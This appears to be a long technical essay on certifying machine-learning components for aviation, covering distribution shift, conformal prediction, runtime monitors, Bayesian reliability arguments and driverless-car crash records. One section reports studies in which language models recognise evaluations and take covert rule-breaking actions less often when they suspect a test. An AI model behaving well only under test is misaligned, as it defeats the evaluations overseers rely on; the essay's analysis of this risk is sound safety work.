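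Some distribution shift is unavoidable, because developers collect test images before the system enters service and the aircraft type then flies for decades. In that time, airlines open new routes, airports repaint runways and mechanics replace cameras.

### How much a small difference can cost

Let $P$ be the distribution of the test data and $Q$ that of the operational data, each covering inputs together with their correct answers. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event:

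$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

"The model gets this input wrong" is one such event. The failure probability in operation can therefore exceed the one in testing by at most this distance:

$$p_{\text{op}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The increase can equal the bound. Suppose the share of images with snowy signs rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 and nothing else differs. The distance is then 0.0499, and the failure probability of the network that misses every snowy sign rises by exactly that amount.

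The distance also equals the smallest share of operational inputs that one would have to replace to turn $Q$ into $P$. To use this argument to extend a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ from the test to operation, an applicant would have to show that the two distributions match except for about one input in ten million.

Suppose that low sun reflected by a wet runway appears in one operational image in 10,000 and in no test image, and that the model fails on 10% of such images. This condition alone contributes

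$$10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$$

to the failure probability, a hundred times the $10^{-7}$ limit. It contributes the same amount whether the developers tested 30 million images or 30 billion. To meet the limit, the condition would have to be a hundred times rarer, or the model a hundred times better at handling it, and the developers can't establish either without data on wet runways in low sun.

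The total variation bound is needlessly pessimistic when the test data contain every operational condition in the wrong proportions. The density ratio $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ is the number of times more often that $z$ occurs in operation than in the test data. If it is at most $W$ everywhere, then

$$p_{\text{op}} = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(Z)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{error on } Z\}\big] \le W\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

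If no input is more than ten times as common in operation as in the tests, the failure probability can rise at most tenfold. The developers can compensate by running ten times as many tests without a failure. To show a failure probability below $10^{-7}$ at 95% confidence, they would need 300 million tests instead of 30 million. That would be expensive, but an applicant could at least plan for it. Including extra images of difficult conditions in the tests keeps $W$ low.

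The ratio is infinite for a condition missing from the tests. If the ratio exceeds $W$ only on a share $\eta$ of operational inputs, the two arguments combine to give $p_{\text{op}} \le W\,p_{\text{test}} + \eta$. More testing reduces the first term but not $\eta$.

### Runway detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Measured effects of shift on runway detectors are far larger than one in ten million. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. They tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight other airports. Its average precision, computed over increasingly strict requirements for how well the predicted and true boxes overlap, was 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. A runway has the same shape at night, but its texture and colours disappear and rows of lights mark its edges.

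Training on simulated night images, with no real ones, raised the detectors' night score to between 42 and 44. Developers can therefore substantially improve performance in a condition they anticipate. Night is about the easiest condition to anticipate, yet these detectors still scored 14 to 24 points lower at night than by day.

The aircraft's position affects detection, as lighting does. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 simulated images, with separate airports for training and testing. It defines an operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work) by limits on the aircraft's distance and angles relative to the runway. A detector trained only on runways within these limits found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways slightly outside them. A detector whose training included such runways found 7,808.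 The first detector was not trained to find them, so its misses were not strictly errors, but they show how quickly performance can change at the edge of the domain.

Real images are too scarce to measure such effects at low error rates. The test set of the original collection, *LARD* (2023), has 103 of them. Even if a detector made no errors on these, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability on similar images would be 2.9%. Zouzou and colleagues ran their conformal prediction experiments on images from this test set, in which fewer than one in twenty images are real. They could have obtained their overall coverage of about 75% even if the calibrated boxes had cut off the runway in every real image.

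### Reweighting the calibration data

Developers who know how the distribution has changed can correct for it. In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but the distribution of answers for a given input stays the same. Each calibration point counts in proportion to its density ratio $w(x_i)$. For a new input $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

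$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i) + w(x)\Big).$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

In the earlier example with 19 calibration images, an error rate of 10% gave a margin of 46 metres. Suppose the two largest errors, 46 and 71 metres, came from the only two rainy approaches, and that rain occurs on 10% of approaches in the calibration distribution and 20% in operation. A rainy image then has weight 2 and a dry one 0.89. For a new dry image, the weights, including its own, add up to 20, so the errors within the margin must have 90% of that, or 18. The errors up to 46 metres have a total weight of only 17.1, so the margin grows to 71 metres. If it rained on 30% of operational approaches, a new rainy image would have no finite margin, because two rainy calibration images would be too few.

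If the ratio can be as high as $W$, the method needs roughly $W/\alpha$ calibration points to give a finite range for every input. For $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ and $W = 10$, that is 100 million points, which is consistent with the density-ratio argument for held-out tests.

Covariate shift is a strong assumption for a landing camera. A narrow runway seen from nearby can look much like a wide one seen from farther away. If an airline starts flying to airports with narrower runways, the same image may correspond to a shorter distance, and weighting the images cannot correct for that.

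Developers also need to know the density ratio, which they can only estimate for images. Zaytsev and colleagues estimated such weights, and their intervals fell short of nominal coverage. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) relates the possible loss of coverage to the average relative error of the estimated ratio. An average error of 1% would be very good for camera images, but it could still reduce coverage by roughly a percentage point, which is about 100,000 times a limit of $10^{-7}$.

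Even with a known ratio, uneven weights waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If a condition makes up 1% of 1,000 calibration images but half of those in operation, the effective sample size is about 40. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses ratios that are occasionally very large. If the chance that the ratio exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-1.5}$, the error in coverage can shrink with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Reducing the error tenfold would then take 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes learning ratios with a fixed upper limit. This makes the estimates more stable but gives too little weight to the conditions most underrepresented in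 the calibration data.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested weighted conformal prediction on engineering data. Under moderate shift, where the density ratio exists and the theory applies, the method abstained on up to 76% of points. In the benchmark's most dangerous shifts, which were in data on engine wear and air quality, the answers changed in ways that the inputs did not reveal. Choosing models by their performance on the original data also had erratic effects. For one method, it cut coverage after the shift from 100% to 54% on a naval dataset and raised it from 25% to 72% on an energy dataset.

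### Drift of an unknown kind

Other methods do without a density ratio. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer choose a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration point, for example a higher one for recent data. They make no assumption about the joint distribution of the data and prove that coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by at most

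$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration points followed by the new point, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the $i$th calibration point and the new point swapped. For exchangeable data, swapping does not change the distribution of the sequence, so the loss is zero. For independent data, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two swapped points.

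The theorem is reassuring at ordinary error rates. If all the calibration images come from distributions at a distance of 0.01 from the current one, coverage falls by at most two percentage points, for example from 90% to 88%. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction dropped far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to 90%. At $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, a loss of two percentage points is 200,000 times the allowed error rate. Giving more weight to recent data doesn't solve this, because the method still needs about ten million calibration points of similar weight, and the distribution would have to move by no more than about $10^{-7}$ while they were collected.

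A tighter version of the bound replaces the distance between the test and operational data with the distance between the prediction errors on them, so it ignores changes that don't affect the model's accuracy. For example, repainting an airport terminal changes the images a lot but may not change the errors. However, to use this version, the applicant must know how the errors are distributed in operation, which is what the applicant was trying to establish.

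Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, corrects itself during operation. After each prediction, the system learns whether its range contained the true answer and adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next range. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never goes below $-\gamma$, and for a similar reason never above $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions then gives

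$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses. However, it limits only the long-run frequency of misses. All the misses could occur in fog, as long as the ranges are wide enough in clear air to bring the average miss rate down.

At strict targets, the method achieves that frequency by reporting infinite ranges, which are useless. With $\alpha = 10^{-7}$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by almost $\gamma$, and each later success raises it by only $\gamma \times 10^{-7}$. After a single miss, the system therefore reports an infinite range for about ten million predictions, or nearly 12 days of continuous filming at ten images a second. With a step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound guarantees a miss frequency within $10^{-7}$ of the target only after about a billion predictions.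 Someone must also supply the true answer soon after each prediction. A landing system might get it from satellite positioning, but the correction would come too late for the landing on which the miss occurred.

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that no method can do much better without further assumptions. For any procedure whose ranges are always finite, and any small $\varepsilon$, there is a changed process in which all the data up to some moment and the next input look exactly as before, but the next answer differs. The procedure can't detect this change in advance, and with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, its chance of missing that answer is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A regulator who wants finite ranges must therefore accept some assumption about how operational data can change.

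### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

One such assumption is that the operational distribution lies within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. Developers can then choose a distributionally robust threshold, meaning one that works for every distribution within that distance. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the allowed change by two numbers. Every score may move by up to $r$, and a share $\eta$ may move anywhere. They prove that the worst-case threshold is $r$ plus the ordinary threshold for coverage $1-\alpha+\eta$.

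In the example with 19 calibration images, suppose that dirt on the lens may increase any error by up to 10 metres, and that 5% of operational images may be of a completely new kind. To keep the error rate at 10%, the system must take the threshold for 5%, which is 71 metres, and add 10 metres. The margin is then 81 metres instead of 46.

The approach is useful here because it covers conditions that are absent from the calibration data, which many earlier robust methods did not. But when $\eta$ reaches $\alpha$, the worst-case threshold is no longer informative. For an error rate of $10^{-7}$, the developers must be sure that fewer than one in ten million operational inputs is of a completely new kind. They have to supply $\eta$ themselves because they can't determine it from the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*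 (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that robust methods in general require a known bound on the discrepancy.

Long and colleagues also suggest that a robust method, which adds a fixed margin to a lower score, may have an advantage at low error rates. The conformal threshold can overshoot where the largest calibration scores are sparse, and the robust method may avoid this. The size of the margin depends on properties of the unknown distribution, so the developer would be relying on an assumption about the rarest errors in place of missing data.

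Total variation distance doesn't measure how much each input changes, so it can be as large for a slight blur as for an unrecognizable scene. Some recent work uses distances that account for the size of the change. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, train the model so that its scores change less when the distribution does. On six datasets, their method reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. This is real progress for a system with a 10% error rate, but the remaining gap is 320,000 times a limit of $10^{-7}$.

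### Testing whether the data are representative

All these repairs need some knowledge of how far operational data differ from test data, so the next step is to measure the difference. EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of datasets among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation. Its joint report with the company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), examines the available checks. It requires both the development data and the operational data to be independent samples from the same operational distribution, but acknowledges that no statistical test can give a definite yes or no on whether they are.

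Images have too many dimensions to compare their distributions directly. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the images a camera could take fill only a small, irregular part of that space. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a few properties, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. If the test images have the wrong distribution of brightness, their overall distribution is wrong too. But two collections can match in every listed property and still differ, for example if only one contains wet runways in low sun. Correcting an image doesn't remove the problem either, because a very dark image that software has brightened to the usual level may contain less detail than a picture taken in good light.

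People also leave properties off the list because they don't know what a network relies on. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. Nobody would have thought to compare how often traffic cones appeared in the test data and in operation.

Such a comparison can miss small differences. Suppose 10% of test images show fog, and a developer compares 10,000 independent test images with 10,000 operational ones. At the usual 5% significance level, the share of foggy images must differ by about 1.2 percentage points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of $10^{-7}$ would take about $1.4\times10^{14}$ images from each source. Such precision is unnecessary for a condition that the tests cover well,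 because a small change in its frequency barely affects the density ratio.

Conditions missing from the test data are a more serious problem. A 95% chance of seeing even one example of a condition that makes up $10^{-7}$ of operation requires 30 million independent operational images, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. Someone must then notice that this image differs from the others. Before the system enters service, developers have only images from flights that they hope are similar to operational ones.

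Combinations of conditions make this harder still. If developers list ten properties and divide each into five ranges, they get nearly ten million combinations. A test set of 30 million images would average about three images per combination, too few to conclude much about any one of them.

Developers can avoid the assumption by labeling a random sample of operational inputs and recomputing the bound. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists recent methods that audit a model this way when the shift is unknown. For a fixed model, this is a new held-out test that needs the same sample sizes as before and covers only the period the sample came from.

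### Monitors during flight

Instead of showing in advance that unfamiliar inputs are rare, designers can try to recognize them in flight and withhold the model's output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three such monitors on runway detection:

- A monitor of the operational design domain used the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it was within the permitted approach.
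- An out-of-distribution detector flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images.
- A model monitor compared the network's internal values with those that had accompanied correct detections in training.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for the position of the box. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

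| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All together | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another and together catch about half of the errors. But the monitors reject 41% of all images to do this. The errors they catch amount to 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. Images that pass all three monitors are therefore only slightly less likely to produce errors than the rest. The design-domain monitor and the out-of-distribution detector did barely better than chance. Dario and colleagues consider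 the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

By one measure, the out-of-distribution detector did better when they damaged the images artificially. It caught every error under medium and strong defocus, but only because it rejected every image. It was much less sensitive to an effect like looking through frosted glass. At medium strength, this effect raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, and the out-of-distribution detector and the model monitor together missed 71% of those errors, compared with 68% at mild strength. An image can therefore have ordinary brightness, saturation and edges and still cause the network to make errors.

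It is also hard to say where a design domain ends. When Dario and colleagues checked the training images of *LARD* against their own definition of the domain, only 64% were inside it. They couldn't monitor the weather because the images came with no information about it.

An airline could also count a monitor's alarms to detect whether operation as a whole has changed. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of ordinary images, and a new condition appears in one image in 10,000 and is always flagged. The alarm rate then rises from 5% to about 5.01%. Even if the airline knows the normal rate exactly, it needs about 30 million independent images to detect this rise reliably.

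Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the model's outputs against one another instead of comparing inputs with past data. They adapt a technique from satellite navigation, where a receiver uses more satellites than it needs and looks for measurements that don't fit together. Their system looks for predicted runway points that don't fit a single aircraft position. This check can catch errors in conditions nobody anticipated, but it misses errors that are consistent with one another, for example if the network finds all the corners of a parallel taxiway instead of the runway.

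In the wet-runway example, the unforeseen condition contributed $10^{-5}$ to the failure probability. A monitor would have to catch 99% of the resulting failures to reduce that contribution to $10^{-7}$, and the developers would have to demonstrate this detection rate without any examples of the condition.

### Models that can recognize a test

The total variation bound allows for the worst case, in which errors are concentrated on inputs missing from the tests. It usually looks too pessimistic because one can reasonably hope that the errors of a system such as a runway detector don't follow that pattern. The worst case becomes realistic when a model can distinguish tests from real use. Such a model may behave well on every input that looks like a test and differently on the rest, in which case even a perfect test result supports a bound only on its behavior during testing.

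Language models can distinguish tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to come from a test. The samples came from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript higher than a random real one with probability 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. Human judges reached 0.92. Gemini's result is possible only if the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is at least 0.42, so for these data the bound would permit almost any failure probability in real use.

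Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and evidence suggests it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. In its written reasoning, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear in real use. Both studies used models from 2025, and more capable models may be better at recognizing tests.

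This is hardly a concern for a small network that only draws boxes around runways, because nothing in its training would link signs of a test to a different output. It would matter for a language model that advises pilots or controllers. Drawing more test inputs from the same source does not help, because the model could recognize those too. The inputs would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, and the most direct way to get them is to record real inputs during operation.

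## Operating experience and prior belief

Service records come from real operating conditions, so nobody has to argue that test images resemble those conditions. They also give a failure rate per hour directly. But showing at 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, according to the formula for failure-free tests, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

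### The case against testing for ultra-reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. They worked at NASA and wrote about conventional software, but they defined its failure probability much as Pai does for a neural network. Their example is a system that is allowed to fail with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, so a test that ends at the first failure would last 1.14 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

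Extrapolating from a program's debugging record does not make the testing time practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing bugs had reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their target allows a failure probability of $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

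Redundancy looks more promising if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, a rate that a feasible test can measure, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about $3\times10^{-12}$ of inputs. At one input a second, that is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli note that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$ per hour.

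Testing for independence brings back the original problem, because joint failures have to be about as rare as the target allows for system failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of $3\times10^{-10}$ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence where failures are common enough to observe, but can never confirm it for an ultra-reliable system.

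Their argument doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe, and it is much weaker for less demanding targets. Showing a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate in a year. For $10^{-7}$, a thousand such aircraft would need ten years.

### What a failure-free record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In this approach, an assessor describes beliefs about the unknown failure rate $\lambda$ with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

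If $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the assessor initially considers every value of $\lambda$ equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each value by $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the chance that it would have produced this record. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the density $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

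$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The assessor can be 95% confident only that it will survive the next 53 hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. The chance of a failure in the next hour is $1/(t_0+1)$, which is also the lowest error rate that conformal prediction can guarantee with $t_0$ calibration points.

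Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give the system a 46% chance before the test. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

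A developer's good track record gives only modest support for such a prior. If a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that the next system succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

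Littlewood and Strigini regard a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour as a reasonable requirement. They calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of even one failure over 30 years. But the fleet would fly only roughly 100 million hours in that time, about a thirtieth of the experience needed to demonstrate the rate. They recommend designing systems so that software need not be that reliable, and cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand.

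### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this value". Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with such a partial belief and reports the result for the worst one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

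In their main example, the claim is that a car causes fatalities no more often than human drivers did in the United States in 2013, when the rate was $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ per mile. The assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car's rate is at most a hundredth of that, $\varepsilon = 1.09\times10^{-10}$.

The worst prior puts all its weight on two points. The 90% sits exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate the belief allows. The other 10% sits just above $p$, where the claim is false but the car is as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. The odds in favor of the claim are therefore 9 to 1 at the start, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Since $n$ miles without a fatality multiply the odds by $e^{n(p-\varepsilon)}$, the number needed is

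$$n = \frac{\log(19/9)}{p-\varepsilon} = \frac{0.747}{1.079\times10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}.$$

The ordinary calculation for failure-free tests gives a requirement of 275 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% sure that the system meets the engineering goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The same formulas apply to the catastrophic limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour. In the table below, the assessor has some degree of belief that the true rate is at most $10^{-11}$. The last column uses a related theorem, which Zhao and colleagues cite, that bounds the average failure probability instead of giving a confidence level. An average probability is closer to the FAA's definition of its targets.

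| Prior belief that the rate is at most $10^{-11}$ per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in $10^{-9}$ | Failure-free hours for an average of $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None, all rates equally plausible | 3.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 280 million |
| 90% | 750 million | 40 million |

At 95% confidence, a 90% belief cuts the required hours by more than 2 billion, to 750 million, which is still over seven times what the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies in 30 years. A large fleet could fly the 40 million hours in the last column in about a decade. In the worst case, however, that average includes about a 4% chance that the true rate is 26 times the limit. The two columns also rest on different worst-case priors, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong one for a given measure produces results that are too optimistic.

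No amount of failure-free operation supports a claim stronger than the initial belief. If the assessor has said nothing about rates below $10^{-11}$, the worst prior gives those rates no probability. A single failure also adds many miles to the evidence required. To claim a rate of $4.12\times10^{-9}$ per mile after one fatality, an assessor who considered all rates equally plausible would need 1.15 billion miles, while one with the 90% belief would need 3.88 billion. The 90% belief allows for an almost perfect car, which would hardly ever have a fatality, so the fatality counts heavily in favor of the bad alternative.

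### Where belief in a neural network could come from

The reduction in required hours depends on a prior belief that testing cannot justify. Establishing a failure rate of $10^{-11}$ per hour at 90% confidence would take 230 billion failure-free hours of operation, about 77 times the 3 billion hours that the belief is supposed to reduce.

Zhao and colleagues think other evidence can justify the prior belief, mostly evidence about the equipment around the network. For example, a driverless car can have a simple safety subsystem that only brings the car to a stop. Engineers can build this subsystem without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would then look at how many similar subsystems, verified the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Failure-free simulation could strengthen the belief, as could automated testing and formal verification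 of the network itself.

Littlewood and Strigini argue, however, that past success justifies strong belief only when there are many similar systems with long records. Safety-critical neural networks have few such records. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of the machine-learning parts correct. Verifying small neighborhoods around individual inputs does not justify the belief that a system fails only once in 100 billion hours.

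Both answers can be right. A verified backup can justify confidence in the car or aircraft as a whole, provided that it works when the network fails, but it is not evidence that the network itself is reliable. For the network alone, the method is more useful at modest targets. An assessor who is 90% sure of a rate below $10^{-4}$ per mile needs about 830 failure-free miles to claim $10^{-3}$, instead of 3,000. The assessor can base that prior belief on a held-out test, then use the miles to check whether it holds in operation.

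### Driverless cars as a field test

Driverless cars, which rely on machine learning for their core functions, are the largest field test of a learned system in a safety-critical role. According to a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Showing a fatality rate 20% below the human one, if some fatalities do occur, would take about 5 billion miles. In 2020, when Zhao and colleagues discussed these figures, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads.

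By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. In September 2026, it announced a comparison of its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
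| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The data are clearly sufficient for injuries and airbag deployments, and now for serious injuries too. The published figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95% confidence, three observed crashes are compatible with an underlying average of up to 7.8, so the true reduction is at least about 87% if the human benchmark is accurate.

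The data are not sufficient to draw conclusions about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three fatalities in 271 million miles, so cars only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without one. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison and does not report fatal crashes separately.

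The comparison has held up fairly well over time and when other researchers have made it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

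These results hold for the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five cities get little snow. Human crash records are incomplete, so Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The averages also combine crash types with very different reductions. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

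The evidence is still small by aviation standards. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours. Even with no fatalities, that would support an upper limit on the fatality rate of only about $1.7\times10^{-7}$ per hour, which is 170 times the catastrophic target. Driverless cars can show a benefit because human drivers crash often enough for a comparison, but a landing system has to meet a target so low that there would be almost no failures to count.

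### What a software update does to the record

These calculations all assume that the system doesn't change, but developers regularly update their software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a correction may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The only direct evidence that the correction hasn't done this is another long period without failure. The same concern applies to retraining a neural network.

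Waymo's totals combine all its software releases. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total and that researchers have long pooled data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to evaluate safety technologies. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm the service has prevented so far, but it doesn't establish the safety of the next release. Waymo says it assesses each new release through a separate process before deployment.

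How much an update weakens the safety evidence depends on the severity of the crashes being counted. Suppose a release stays in service for 15 million miles. Human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to judge the release without data from earlier ones. They would have only about three crashes with serious injury or death, so even a release with none would barely show a lower rate than human drivers at 95% confidence.

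Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record an assessor can keep. In their example, version A has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that support the claim of human-level safety, and the developers then replace it with version B. The extra fatality-free miles depend on how sure the assessor is that B is at least as safe as A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Extra fatality-free miles for B |
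|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record counts in B's favor. The assessor had a strong belief about A's safety but knows B's only by comparison with A. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that an almost perfect A is followed by an unacceptable B. A's clean record makes a perfect A more plausible without helping to rule out a bad B. If A drives far enough without a fatality, the number of miles B needs starts to rise again.

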